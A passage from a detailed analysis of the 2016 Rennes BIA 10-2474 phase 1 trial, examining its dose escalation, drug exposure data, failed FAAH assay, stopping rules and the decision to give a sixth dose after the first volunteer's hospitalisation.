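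The experts' objection that Bial raised the dose 2.5-fold instead of doubling it also has a weakness, because doubling would have given the next cohort 40 mg a day, only 10 mg less than the dose that did the harm. Their broader point, that doses should not keep doubling near the top of the range, is much stronger.

### How little a clean cohort proves

Before anyone took 50 mg a day, the best evidence about repeated doses came from six people who had taken 20 mg a day for ten days and stayed well. Suppose that the true risk of serious harm at that dose was p. The chance that all six people would escape is then (1 − p)⁶. To find the largest risk that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

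(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05

The sixth root of 0.05 is about 0.61, so p is about 0.39, or 39%. Smaller risks go undetected far more often. With a true risk of 20%, about a quarter of cohorts would show no harm, and with a risk of 10%, more than half would show none.

Ruling out such risks takes many more people. For the upper limit to fall to 10%, 29 people must take the drug without any of them being harmed. A 5% limit requires 59 people, and a 1% limit requires 299. No sponsor would give each new dose to 299 healthy people, and it would be wrong to try, because a harmful dose would then injure far more of them. Bial's protocol based its group sizes on "empirical considerations" and the literature, with no formal statistical test, and did not claim that its cohorts could exclude any particular risk.

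Combining the earlier cohorts gives only limited information about the risk at 20 mg. Twenty-four people took between 2.5 and 20 mg a day without serious harm, which puts the upper limit on their average risk at about 12%. But if the risk rises with the dose, most of it falls on the six people who took 20 mg. A risk of 39% at 20 mg and zero at the three lower doses would average about 10%, which is within the limit.

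By the same standard, the true risk at 50 mg could also be as low as 42%, even though five of the six people given that dose fell ill. The risk almost certainly rose between 20 and 50 mg, since chance alone would rarely put all five illnesses in one cohort, but the risk at 20 mg could have been anywhere from nearly zero to 39%.

### How steep the curve must be

A change from no illnesses to five looks like a switch, but a smooth curve can produce the same result. Pharmacologists often describe the effect of a drug with an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve that starts nearly flat, climbs, and flattens out again near its maximum. A common formula for it is the Hill equation. Applied to the risk of harm, it reads:

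risk = dʰ ÷ (dʰ + Dʰ)

Here d is the daily dose, D is the dose that harms half of the people who take it, and h is the Hill coefficient, which sets how steep the curve is. The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of people who fall ill for each person who stays well. Multiplying the dose by r multiplies the odds by rʰ.

If the risk at 50 mg was five in six, as observed in the cohort, the odds were 5. If the true risk at 20 mg was 39%, the odds there were about 0.65, so they rose 7.7-fold while the dose rose 2.5-fold. The Hill coefficient is the power to which 2.5 must be raised to give 7.7, or about 2.2. If the true risk at 20 mg was only 5%, the odds rose 95-fold, and the coefficient is about 5.

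The table repeats the calculation for other possible risks at 20 mg. All of these figures are illustrations.

| Assumed risk at 20 mg | Chance that all six stay well | Hill coefficient needed | Dose that harms half | Predicted risk at 30 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 5% | 2.2 | 24 mg | 62% |
| 20% | 26% | 3.3 | 31 mg | 48% |
| 10% | 53% | 4.2 | 34 mg | 37% |
| 5% | 74% | 5.0 | 36 mg | 28% |
| 1% | 94% | 6.8 | 39 mg | 14% |

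With a Hill coefficient of 1, the dose has to rise 81-fold to take the risk from 10% to 90%. With a coefficient of 2.2 it has to rise about sevenfold, and with a coefficient of 5 only 2.4-fold. A 2.5-fold step can therefore cross almost the whole rising part of a steep curve. Nobody takes the doses in between, at which one or two people in six would have symptoms, so the cohort below the step looks healthy and most of the cohort above it falls ill, even though the risk rises smoothly with dose.

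The steeper curves fit the Rennes results better. A coefficient of 2.2 implies a risk of about 12% at 10 mg a day and 3% at 5 mg. The chance that all 24 people in the first four repeated-dose cohorts would escape harm is then about 2%. With a coefficient of 5, it is about 73%.

The ANSM experts also suspected a steep dose-response curve, because in laboratory tests BIA 10-2474 went from not inhibiting FAAH to inhibiting it almost completely over a narrow range of concentrations. The volunteers' results don't support this: if 0.25 mg blocked about half of their FAAH and 5 mg blocked 97%, the Hill coefficient was only about 1.2. The FAAH assay was unreliable, and the harm probably came from off-target effects, which could have a different curve. The harm could therefore still have risen steeply with dose, but the drug's action on FAAH in people is poor evidence that it did.

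The calculation treats the five illnesses as alike, although two were mild, and ignores that the 20 mg cohort took the drug for ten days and the 50 mg cohort for five or six. It also assumes that harm depends on the daily dose. A curve with two adjustable numbers can always be drawn through two points, so the good fit is no evidence that the real curve had this shape. A true jump between 20 and 50 mg would fit just as well.

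A sudden jump in toxicity within each person can produce a smooth curve for the group. Each volunteer may have had a sharp limit above which he fell ill. If those limits differed, the share of people harmed would rise gradually with the dose.

The same curve shows how much the size of the step matters. Suppose that the risk at 20 mg was 5% and the Hill coefficient was 5. The next cohort of six would then have had, on average:

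- one person ill after a rise of 33%, to 27 mg
- between one and two after a rise of 50%, to 30 mg
- nearly four after a doubling, to 40 mg
- five after the actual rise, to 50 mg.

On these assumptions, keeping to the doubling rule would have prevented only about one of the five illnesses, while a modified Fibonacci step would have prevented about four. Penel and Kramar mention that some specialists prefer Fibonacci steps when animal studies show a steep toxicity curve. This is sensible, but a sponsor may not know how steep the curve is in people until it has already raised the dose past the steep part.

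### If the next cohort had taken 30 mg

If Bial had followed the 20 mg cohort with one on 30 mg a day, the outcome would have depended on which measure of dose the harm follows. The two cases below are therefore also illustrations.

In the first case, harm depends on the cumulative dose and starts at about 250 mg, the amount the first man had taken when he fell ill. This assumes that everyone has the same limit and that how quickly they reach it doesn't matter. It also requires something to build up in the body from one day to the next.

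| Daily dose | Day on which the total reaches 250 mg | Total on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 13 (three days after the course ended) | 260 mg |
| 25 mg | 10 | 250 mg |
| 30 mg | 9 | 270 mg |
| 40 mg | 7 | 280 mg |
| 50 mg | 5 | 250 mg |

The 30 mg cohort would have become ill on day nine. A tenth dose would then have brought the volunteers to a total of 300 mg, the same as the last five people given the drug in Rennes. The smaller step would have delayed the accident by four days without preventing it. Even the 20 mg cohort would have been only three doses away from harm.

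A shorter course would have been a better precaution in this case. A cohort taking 50 mg a day for four days would have received 200 mg in total, an amount six people had already tolerated. Bial could then have lengthened the course in stages. Instead, it kept the course at ten days and raised the daily dose by a factor of 2.5, which raised the planned total by the same factor.

In the second case, harm depends on the daily dose, and a few days above some limit are enough to cause it. If everyone has the same limit, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 50 mg, there is a two in three chance that it is above 30 mg and a 30 mg cohort stays well. But after seeing no harm at 30 mg, Bial would presumably have gone on to 40 or 50 mg, where a whole cohort could have fallen ill. Smaller steps would have postponed the harm, and might have made it milder by taking people only slightly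 over the limit, but they would not have reduced the number of people who became ill.

The result is better if the limits vary between people. On the curve with a 5% risk at 20 mg, the risk at 30 mg is 28%. In a cohort of six, there would then be an 86% chance that at least one person fell ill, and on average fewer than two would. If the staff had recognised the illness and stopped, the trial would probably have ended with one or two people ill instead of five.

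The effects of 50 mg a day ranged from no symptoms to death, which is some evidence that people had different limits. However, six people are too few to show how widely those limits varied.

Smaller steps require more cohorts, and each extra cohort exposes six more healthy people to the drug. A modified Fibonacci sequence starting at 2.5 mg needs eleven cohorts to reach 94 mg, nearly twice as many as Bial planned for the whole range up to 100 mg. It is therefore reasonable to double the dose at first and use smaller increases later, provided the change comes early enough.

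Some trials make dose increases smaller only after side effects appear. *Reverse swing‐M, phase 1 study of repurposing mebendazole in recurrent high‐grade glioma* tested a drug in people with brain tumours and let researchers double the dose until a patient had a serious side effect. After that, they could raise it by only 67%, 50%, 40% and then 30–35%. In Rennes, this rule would have allowed doubling up to 40 mg, because no one had recognised a toxic effect before then. The AZD0424 trial's rule, which required smaller increases after 40 mg, would also have allowed the step to 40 mg.

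For BIA 10-2474, it would have been better to slow the dose increases from about 10 mg a day, where the drug was already blocking almost all FAAH. Increases of about 50% from there would have given cohorts at 15, 22.5, 34 and 50 mg. Bial would have reached 50 mg with its seventh repeated-dose cohort, within the protocol's limit of eight, and would have had two more chances to see a mild case before that dose.

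## Using blood measurements before the next step

Before raising a dose, researchers can check how much of the drug reached the blood of people who have already taken it. Bial's protocol called for 26 blood samples for this purpose from each volunteer in the multiple ascending dose part. But the results from the 20 mg cohort were not ready when the 50 mg cohort took its first capsules.

The ANSM experts believed that exposure was by then rising faster than the dose. Rocha and colleagues deny this, and their figures mostly support them between 20 and 100 mg. But the same figures suggest that volunteers cleared the drug more slowly after ten days of dosing than after one.

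### How a modest dose step can become a large exposure step

A drug's half-life is the time its concentration in the blood takes to fall by half. With a half-life of eight hours, an eighth of each dose is left when the next day's capsule arrives, and the new dose adds to it. The leftovers grow until the body removes as much in a day as the person swallows. Pharmacologists call this level the steady state. If f is the fraction left after 24 hours, then

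accumulation ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

The ratio compares a day's exposure at steady state with exposure on the first day.

| Half-life | Left after 24 hours | Accumulation ratio | Doses needed to reach 95% of steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 13% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 10 hours | 19% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 24 hours | 50% | 2.0 | 5 |
| 48 hours | 71% | 3.4 | 9 |

The danger with accumulation is that the half-life may lengthen as the dose rises, which would make exposure rise faster than the dose. If the half-life is the same at 20 and 50 mg, both cohorts accumulate the drug by the same factor, and 2.5 times the dose gives 2.5 times the exposure.

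That can happen when elimination becomes saturated. Enzymes in the liver can break down only so much drug per hour, and once they are working near their limit, extra drug stays in the blood. For a simple saturable process, the average concentration at steady state is

concentration = K × D ÷ (M − D)

M is the most of the drug the body can remove in a day, and K is the concentration at which removal runs at half its maximum rate. If M is 60 mg, the concentration settles at half of K on 20 mg a day and at five times K on 50 mg a day, so a 2.5-fold increase in dose raises exposure tenfold. If M is 150 mg, the same step raises exposure only 3.3-fold. (Both values of M are invented.) At daily doses above M, the concentration never levels off.

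Blood samples can show when elimination of the drug is approaching its limit, because exposure per milligram goes up, the half-life gets longer, and the trough (the concentration just before the next dose) keeps climbing from day to day.

### A delay of one cohort

In the single ascending dose part, Bial's protocol required the team to review drug levels from the 0.25 mg cohort before going on to the next dose. After that, it allowed a lag of one dose, so the team needed the second cohort's drug levels only before starting the fourth. Before each new dose, the team also needed safety results from at least six of the eight people in the latest cohort, up to 48 hours after their last dose.

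For the repeated doses, the protocol required only the "available" drug levels. According to ANSM, from the 10 mg cohort onwards the team chose each dose using results from two cohorts earlier. It therefore based the 50 mg dose on repeated-dose results from 10 mg, which turned a 2.5-fold step into a fivefold extrapolation. The planned 100 mg cohort would have relied on the 20 mg results, also a fivefold extrapolation.

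The ANSM experts attributed the lag to when the cohorts were scheduled and how long the laboratory needed. But the 20 mg cohort had finished 19 days before the 50 mg cohort began, and its first-day samples were at least four weeks old by then. Bial could also have postponed the 50 mg cohort. The experts recommended that in future each cohort should wait for the results of the one immediately below it.

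Two inspectors from the French government's social affairs inspectorate, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), found in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* that the team had gone ahead with the next cohort without the previous cohort's drug levels, although nobody had established that exposure was proportional to dose. They considered Bial's choice of 50 mg not cautious enough. They also regretted that neither ANSM nor the ethics committee had commented on the plan for raising doses, but agreed that the protocol broke no rule.

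Rocha and colleagues reply that Bial already knew the drug levels after single doses of up to 100 mg. Repeated doses of up to 10 mg had given exposure in proportion to the dose, far below the exposure after a single 100 mg dose. They accept that future trials should have such results before the next step, but doubt that the ones missing here would have revealed anything unexpected.

### Exposure per milligram

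The ANSM experts argued that exposure rose faster than the dose, most likely because elimination became saturated somewhere between 40 and 100 mg. Rocha and colleagues found no such effect in the volunteers at any dose. A simple test of the two claims is to divide exposure by dose, because the ratio stays constant if exposure is proportional to dose. The table does this for single doses, using the average exposures that Rocha and colleagues published, in nanogram-hours per millilitre.

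| Single dose | Exposure (AUC to infinity) | Exposure per mg | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 mg | 142 | 114 | 6.5 hours |
| 2.5 mg | 338 | 135 | 7.0 hours |
| 5 mg | 752 | 150 | 6.6 hours |
| 10 mg | 1,614 | 161 | 7.0 hours |
| 20 mg | 4,168 | 208 | 8.7 hours |
| 40 mg | 8,829 | 221 | 7.8 hours |
| 100 mg | 23,166 | 232 | 9.1 hours |

Exposure per milligram doubles over the whole range, so the ANSM experts were right that exposure rose faster than the dose. But nearly all of the increase comes below 20 mg. Exposure per milligram rises by only 5% between 40 and 100 mg, where the experts suspected saturation. It rises by 11% between 20 and 100 mg, which could easily be chance with six people in each of those cohorts.

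Part of the rise at low doses may come from the measurements. After 1.25 mg, so little drug was in the blood that the laboratory could measure only 69% of the exposure directly and had to extrapolate the rest. After 100 mg, it measured 99% directly. If the extrapolation was too low at the smallest doses, exposure there would look less than proportional to dose.

*Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics of single oral doses of BI 187004* reports a similar pattern for a drug that blocks a different enzyme. Exposure to that drug was not proportional to dose between 2.5 and 360 mg, but was roughly proportional once the researchers excluded the 2.5 mg group, where some concentrations were too low for a reliable half-life. Low concentrations explain less of the jump between 10 and 20 mg with BIA 10-2474, because the laboratory measured 89% of the exposure at 10 mg directly.

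The ANSM experts also cited animal data, which they described as non-proportional at the highest doses. In their example, the ratio of exposure to dose rose from 960 at 0.1 mg/kg to 1,886 at 1 mg/kg. But 1 mg/kg was a tiny dose for the animal studies, in which monkeys received up to 250 mg/kg. The departure from proportionality was clearest at low doses, as in the volunteers, so it has little bearing on the step to 50 mg.

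Repeated doses are the more relevant test, since only repeated doses did harm.

| Daily dose | Exposure per mg, day 1 | Exposure per mg, day 10 | Half-life, day 1 | Half-life, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 159 | 210 | 6.7 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 5 mg | 142 | 182 | 6.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 10 mg | 139 | 220 | 7.1 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 20 mg | 149 | 233 | 7.7 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 50 mg | 155 | – | 8.7 hours | – |

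On the first day, exposure per milligram was almost the same at every dose. Exposure rose 2.6-fold, from 2,983 to 7,768, when the dose rose 2.5-fold, from 20 to 50 mg. The 100 mg single-dose cohort is further evidence against saturation. Its average peak concentration was 1,772 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 667 on the first day at 50 mg. If 50 mg had been enough to overload elimination, 100 mg should have overloaded it much more.

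The tenth-day column has no figure for 50 mg because nobody at that dose reached the tenth day. The claim that exposure stayed proportional to dose during repeated dosing at 50 mg is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

### The power model and a misprinted row

Rocha and colleagues tested proportionality with a power model, as the protocol had planned:

exposure = a × doseᵇ

Here a is a constant and b is the exponent. If b is 1, exposure is proportional to dose. If b is 1.2, doubling the dose multiplies exposure by 2 to the power 1.2, or about 2.3. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope b, which makes it easy to fit.

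For exposure on the first day of repeated dosing, the exponent was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.21). On the tenth day, without the 50 mg cohort, it was 1.11 (0.93 to 1.29). Rocha and colleagues say that this demonstrated proportionality, but that is too strong, because both intervals include values well above 1 as well as 1 itself. Even with an exponent of 1.29, the top of the tenth-day interval, exposure would rise only 3.3-fold when the dose rose 2.5-fold from 20 to 50 mg.

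A single exponent also averages the slope over the whole dose range, so it can hide a change in slope at the highest doses. Exposure per milligram is a better check for this, and it shows no such change.

The "overall" row at the bottom of the table is wrong for single doses. It gives a 20-fold rise in dose, a 14.5-fold rise in peak concentration and a 19.6-fold rise in exposure, which are identical to the figures for the first day of repeated dosing, from 2.5 to 50 mg. The single doses covered a much wider range. The table below shows the row recalculated from the original table's averages and the dose ranges in its footnote.

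| Measure | Single doses compared | Rise in dose | Printed rise in measure | Recalculated rise in measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak concentration | 1.25 to 100 mg | 80-fold | 14.5-fold | 109-fold |
| Exposure up to the last measurable sample | 2.5 to 100 mg | 40-fold | 19.6-fold | 80-fold |

Exposure rose twice as much as the dose, although the printed row makes the two appear to rise in proportion. Some of that difference again comes from the drug the laboratory could not measure at low doses. AUC to infinity, which includes an estimate of the missing part, rises 69-fold for the 40-fold rise in dose.

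The exponents printed for single doses, 0.93 for peak concentration and 1.05 for exposure, are also identical to the first-day exponents, as are their confidence intervals. A straight line through the logarithms of the seven average exposures to infinity gives an exponent of about 1.17. This estimate is rough because it uses cohort averages instead of individual results.

It looks like a copying error, and the correct averages are available to check. But the error removes the support for the claim that exposure was proportional "across the entire dose range". Rocha and colleagues have much stronger support between 20 and 100 mg, the range that matters for the 50 mg cohort.

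### Slower removal after repeated doses

The ANSM experts also argued that the troughs in the 50 mg cohort were still rising slightly up to the fifth and sixth doses, and that some volunteers had not reached steady state. They concluded that these volunteers were removing the drug more slowly than earlier results had suggested.

This is hard to verify because Bial's protocol scheduled trough samples only before the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth doses, so each person in the 50 mg cohort can have provided only a few measurements. Rocha and colleagues judged by eye that the drug reached steady state within five to six days, although the protocol had planned a statistical test.

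Still, their own figures support the experts' suspicion that removal of the drug slowed. A drug with a half-life of ten hours should come within 5% of steady state after two doses. This one took five or six days, which suggests a half-life closer to 24 hours. The drug also accumulated more than expected. At 20 mg a day, exposure on the tenth day was 1.56 times exposure on the first. The first-day half-life of 7.7 hours would give a ratio of only 1.13, and even the tenth-day half-life would give only 1.24.

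Clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the body frees of drug each hour, fell between the first and tenth days in all four cohorts that finished the course. It fell by 17% at 2.5 mg, 19% at 5 mg, 31% at 10 mg and 28% at 20 mg. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because staff could measure the drug for only 24 hours after the first dose before giving the next one, but measured it for 72 hours after the tenth. However, when staff measured the drug for 72 hours after a single dose, its half-life was still shorter than the tenth-day half-life at each of these doses. A drug that slows its own breakdown would produce this pattern, but these figures cannot show whether BIA 10-2474 did so.

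Repeated dosing raised exposure too little to take the 50 mg cohort beyond levels already reached with a single 100 mg dose. Exposure in the lower-dose cohorts grew by an average factor of 1.44 over ten days. The same growth in the 50 mg cohort would give a daily exposure of about 11,200 at steady state, roughly half the 23,166 produced by a single 100 mg dose. (Rocha and colleagues put the steady-state level at about two-thirds of that in the 100 mg cohort, but their averages give about half for both exposure and peak concentration.) Even someone with exposure 40% above the 50 mg cohort's average would have stayed well below the average after 100 mg.

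Rats had also tolerated higher exposure. According to Bial's protocol, daily exposure after three months at the NOAEL of 10 mg/kg was 18,900 in males and 23,100 in females. The volunteers on 50 mg a day were therefore on course to reach little more than half the exposure that had caused no visible harm in rats.

Mallet and colleagues also thought it unlikely that the drug had built up to a toxic level over several days. They reasoned that the body usually compensates when a drug blocks one of its enzymes, and that other FAAH inhibitors had caused no similar illness in animals. Neither point rules out a build-up that did harm through an off-target effect. The measured drug levels are better evidence against a large build-up in the blood.

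### What the missing results would have added

The 20 mg results would probably not have stopped Bial from going to 50 mg. They might even have encouraged it.

The most worrying result for repeated doses came from the 10 mg cohort, whose results the team had. On the tenth day, exposure at 10 mg was 2.4 times exposure at 5 mg, although the dose had only doubled. If that trend had continued, daily exposure at 50 mg would have reached about 17,000. The 20 mg results, which the team lacked, showed that the next doubling raised exposure only 2.1-fold. Scaling up from 20 mg in proportion gives about 11,600, so those results would have made the next step look safer. Even the higher forecast was below the exposure after a single 100 mg dose.

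The 20 mg results also contained two mild signs of change. The half-life had reached 10.2 hours, and a breakdown product called BIA 10-2631, undetectable on the first day, had appeared by the tenth. Exposure to it was only about 4% of exposure to the drug, and the laboratory had already found it after a single dose of 100 mg. A very cautious team might have asked for a smaller step, but the protocol set no limit on exposure or half-life that would have required one.

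This does not excuse the delay, because the team could not know that the missing results would be reassuring. With the imaginary drug that the body can remove at no more than 60 mg a day, exposure rises 2.2-fold between 5 and 10 mg, which looks close to proportional. It rises 2.5-fold between 10 and 20 mg, and tenfold between 20 and 50 mg. A team that waited for the 20 mg results would have much more evidence that the trend was getting steeper than a team that relied on the 10 mg results.

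d'Autume and Duhamel were therefore right to criticise the decision on the information available at the time. Bial did have a partial defence, since a single dose of 100 mg had already shown that the body could handle high concentrations for a day. Single doses could not show whether removal would slow down after a week of capsules, and that was the reason for giving repeated doses at all.

### The enzyme test that failed

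The team also lacked a reliable measurement of what the drug did to FAAH. Under Bial's protocol, this was to be the main measure of the drug's effect. Staff were to take nine blood samples on the day before the first dose to measure each volunteer's normal enzyme activity. In the single ascending dose part, they were to take twelve more, from just before the dose until 72 hours after it. Laboratory workers would isolate white blood cells and add anandamide. The cells' FAAH would break this down, releasing a chemically labelled fragment, and the amount of that fragment would indicate how much working enzyme was left.

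The test did not meet its accuracy standard. Rocha and colleagues write that "accuracy failure" made a direct evaluation of FAAH activity impossible, and mention that researchers testing another inhibitor, V158866, had similar trouble. Rocha and colleagues still use the same measurements to estimate that inhibition was close to its maximum from 5 mg. They don't say when Bial learned of the failure, so it is unclear whether the people who chose 50 mg knew the test was unreliable.

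The failure could not delay the trial, because no dose increase depended on the test. The protocol required the team to consider safety, tolerability and drug levels before each increase, but not FAAH activity. This was odd because one of the trial's aims was to find the dose that produced maximum FAAH inhibition. The ANSM experts later recommended that trials adjust doses to the drug's measured effects as well as its concentration.

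Bial had a substitute in anandamide, which the laboratory measured separately. A single dose of 2.5 mg raised volunteers' exposure to anandamide from 15 nanogram-hours per millilitre on placebo to 101. A dose 40 times as large raised it only to 188. Anandamide is an indirect measure of FAAH activity, but a curve this flat strongly suggests that most of the enzyme is already blocked.

The lack of a reliable FAAH test mattered more than the missing 20 mg drug levels, which would have suggested that 50 mg was a normal next step. A reliable test would have shown that there was very little left to gain from a higher dose, but the team would also have needed a rule requiring them to act on the result.

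### Steep exposure or steep harm

Illness can appear suddenly after a dose step because exposure rises much faster than the dose, or because harm rises steeply with exposure. The ANSM experts invoked both causes when they tried to explain why the toxicity seemed so sudden, but the blood measurements can help to distinguish them.

Suppose that exposure follows the power model with exponent b, and that the odds of harm follow a Hill curve for exposure with coefficient s. Multiplying the dose by r multiplies exposure by rᵇ, and that in turn multiplies the odds of harm by rᵇˢ. The steepness of harm with respect to dose, h, is therefore the product of the two:

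h = b × s

If the risk of serious harm was 5% at 20 mg and five in six at 50 mg, h is about 5. With the tenth-day exponent of 1.11, s is 4.5, so the risk still rises very steeply with exposure. Using 1.29, the top of the confidence interval, lowers s only to 3.9.

Nonlinear exposure can explain the whole jump in harm only if exposure rose enormously between the two doses. If harm rises gently with exposure (s = 1), the step from 20 to 50 mg would have had to raise exposure nearly 100-fold. Even if the risk at 20 mg was as high as 39%, exposure would have had to rise 7.7-fold. On the first day, exposure was 2.6 times as high at 50 mg as at 20 mg. For that difference to reach 7.7-fold by the end of the first week, clearance would have had to fall by about three quarters. Trough concentrations would then have risen sharply, but the ANSM experts described only a slight rise.

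So most of the steepness must lie in the harm itself, or in something daily exposure does not capture. The 100 mg cohort makes the second possibility plausible. Those six volunteers probably had a higher peak and more exposure in one day than anyone in the 50 mg cohort, and they stayed well. Rocha and colleagues conclude that the 50 mg cohort's exposure never jumped above a level already shown to be safe. That is probably true of peak and daily exposure, but not of total exposure. Judging by first-day clearance, five doses of 50 mg gave about a third more total exposure than ten doses of 20 mg, and nearly twice as much as one dose of 100 mg.

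Drug levels in the blood are also a poor guide to effects that outlast the drug. BIA 10-2474's block on FAAH is one such effect, and *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* reports the same for Janssen's inhibitor. An unwanted effect on another protein could also persist and grow with each dose while trough drug levels stayed nearly flat.

Animal data suggested that blood levels might not reflect all the drug in the body. When researchers gave animals radioactively labelled BIA 10-2474 by mouth, the total radioactivity had a half-life of 45 hours in rats and 104 hours in dogs, according to Bial's protocol. The label could have been in harmless breakdown products, and the animals excreted nearly all of it within 72 hours. But a small remainder stayed much longer than the drug stayed in the volunteers' blood, and the drug could also have built up in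 the brain, where nobody could take samples.

Waiting for the previous cohort's drug levels protects volunteers when the next step would raise exposure out of proportion to the dose. It helps little when ordinary exposure becomes harmful after several days, because blood levels can look normal until people fall ill. To guard against that kind of harm, a sponsor needs a lower maximum dose, shorter courses at first, or tests that can detect early injury.

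## Deciding whether to continue after the first illness

At 8 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2016, Biotrial's staff gave the 50 mg cohort its sixth dose. One of its members had gone to hospital the evening before, and Biotrial had had no news of him since about 10 p.m. Two hours after the dose, a hospital doctor rang to say that the man had had a massive stroke.

The protocol did not require Biotrial to wait for news of the sick volunteer before dosing the others again. The French government's inspectors thought it should have waited anyway, and they were right. But it is much less certain that waiting would have kept the other volunteers well, because the man who died had fallen ill after only five doses.

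### Sunday 10 January

The best evidence for these days is Biotrial's timeline and a log from Rennes University Hospital. Both are annexes to the report by d'Autume and Duhamel of the social affairs inspectorate (IGAS). The published timeline omits most medical details, so it often gives the time of a symptom without saying what the symptom was.

The man took his fifth dose at about 8 a.m. Around 9 a.m. he had a minor complaint that did not suggest a neurological problem. Two hours later he had another that, in hindsight, might have suggested one, but it passed within an hour. A doctor saw him walking about in mid-afternoon and did not examine him. He then slept until 6.30 p.m. When he woke, the other volunteers told a member of staff that something was wrong. Some of his symptoms had begun at 3.30 p.m., but he had not mentioned them.

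The duty doctor found alarming signs and called the investigator on call. The investigator asked for a second examination half an hour later, consulted a colleague and decided to send the man to hospital. The ambulance reached Biotrial at 8.46 p.m., and the hospital registered him at 9.28 p.m. Biotrial wrote to the hospital that the symptoms were possibly linked to the drug. The inspectors had no serious criticism of the man's care up to this point, since doctors had seen him four times that day.

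At about 10 p.m. a hospital doctor rang Biotrial to ask whether it could take the man back for observation after a scan, as the hospital was short of beds. Biotrial's duty doctor refused because he did not think he could monitor the man properly there.

Hospital staff checked the man seven times during the night, and a trainee neurologist saw him at 11.30 p.m. He could not have an MRI scan because the machine did not run at night. At 7.30 a.m. staff called the trainee back and repeated the request for an urgent MRI.

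### The sixth dose and the halt

At 7.55 a.m. the duty doctor briefed the colleague who was about to give out the capsules and mentioned having refused to take the man back. Seven volunteers then took their sixth dose, five on the drug and two on placebo. At 8.22 a.m. a doctor examined one of the five, who had reported odd sensations, and found nothing abnormal.

Biotrial called the hospital for news at about 9 a.m. According to Biotrial's timeline, the hospital replied that the man was having his MRI and that a doctor would call back. The hospital's log puts the scan at 10.45 a.m., so this was probably a misunderstanding. The call about the stroke came at 10 a.m.

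At midday the principal investigator went to the intensive care unit, where a doctor suspected a type of brain swelling that the drug could have caused. Biotrial then broke the trial's code for this one volunteer and confirmed that he was on the drug. That afternoon Biotrial and Bial agreed to stop dosing, and at 5.30 p.m. staff told the volunteers.

The other five went into hospital over the next four days.

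| Volunteer | What alerted the doctors | First arrival at hospital | In hospital from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Other volunteers noticed symptoms during a game, 12 January | 12 January, 6.55 p.m.; back at Biotrial that night | 13 January |
| Third | He got worse overnight, 13 January | 13 January, 9.19 a.m. | 13 January |
| Fourth | A routine examination, 13 January | 13 January, 5.37 p.m. | 13 January |
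| Fifth | A second reading of his scan, 14 January | 13 January, evening, for a scan | 14 January |
| Sixth | Nothing; he had no symptoms | 13 January, evening, for a scan | 15 January |

The ANSM experts' report gives two conflicting ranges of dates for the later admissions. The range of 13 to 15 January is correct, since it matches the hospital's log, the inspectors' account and ANSM's *Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016). The other range, 11 to 13 January, may have come from the days when three of the volunteers first reported symptoms or had an abnormal examination. The hospital's log also dates the man's death to 17 January, a week after his admission. One press account incorrectly gave the interval as nine days.

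The third volunteer, who had reported odd sensations on the Monday morning, told a doctor on the Tuesday evening that he had had another symptom since 8 January, the day of his third dose. If the drug caused that symptom, the first sign of trouble came two days before anyone went to hospital, when each member of the cohort had taken a total of only 150 mg. But the published timeline does not name the symptom, and it may have been an ordinary headache.

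Staff asked about symptoms every morning before giving the capsules. d'Autume and Duhamel cite research suggesting that paid volunteers tend to report less and, once in a trial, to want to stay in it. d'Autume and Duhamel accept that the visual symptoms and headaches in the 10 mg cohort were no reason to stop the trial, but think they should have led to closer neurological monitoring. Bial replied that it relied on reports of adverse events, and that behavioural tests would have added little in such small cohorts. That is fair for comparing averages between doses, but a test can also reveal a change in one man's speech or memory since the day before.

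### A rule that needed four people

Under Bial's protocol, the team had to stop raising the dose if any of the following happened within one cohort:

- at least four people had severe adverse events of the same kind, related to the drug
- at least six had significant laboratory abnormalities related to the drug
- at least six had significant changes of the same kind in vital signs such as blood pressure, or in their electrocardiograms, related to the drug.

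In clinical trials, a "severe" event is intense enough to stop someone from doing their usual activities, while a "serious" event is one that kills, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or leaves a lasting disability. The Rennes rule counted severe events but had no provision for serious ones, so if one volunteer had died, it would not have required the team even to cancel the next dose increase.

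The rule also specified only when the team must not go on to 100 mg a day with the next cohort, not when it must stop giving capsules to people already on 50 mg. These were minimum criteria, and Bial and Biotrial could stop at any time on other grounds. On the morning of 11 January, however, the decision depended entirely on the judgement of the doctors on duty.

The rule was very lax, even for deciding on dose increases. Only six people in each cohort took the drug, so the limit of four cases meant two thirds of those exposed. A laboratory abnormality had to affect all six to reach its limit. The inspectors found that other protocols called for stopping when a third of the volunteers had severe events, which means three people in a cohort of eight. The table shows how often each limit would be reached among six people on the drug, assuming nobody on placebo falls ill.

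| True risk of severe illness | One or more ill | Three or more ill | Four or more ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 74% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 98% | 66% | 34% |
| 83% | nearly 100% | 99% | 94% |

A dose that severely harms half of the people who take it would not trigger the four-person rule two times out of three. The rule makes some sense for headaches or nausea, which are common and have to be tolerated to some extent in a trial, but not for an illness that can kill the first person who gets it.

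If the team had used the same count to decide when to stop dosing, the other volunteers would have taken two more capsules, bringing their totals to 400 mg each, before doctors found the fourth case on the afternoon of 13 January. Dosing might have continued even longer, since only three of the five people who fell ill are known to have become severely ill.

A trial could instead stop dosing everyone as soon as one person has a serious illness that the drug might have caused, and European regulators later adopted a rule of this kind. In Rennes, the rule would not have interrupted the trial before the 50 mg cohort, because none of the 108 people who had taken the drug or a placebo by then had had a serious adverse event. The earlier cohorts therefore give no support to the usual objection that coincidences will interrupt trials for no reason.

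### Whether Biotrial should have asked

d'Autume and Duhamel found that Biotrial had failed in its duty to protect the volunteers, because it gave the sixth dose without first finding out how the man in hospital was. Staff told them that they had expected him back, that the hospital had not called, and that nobody had asked the question. Biotrial had a great many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation.

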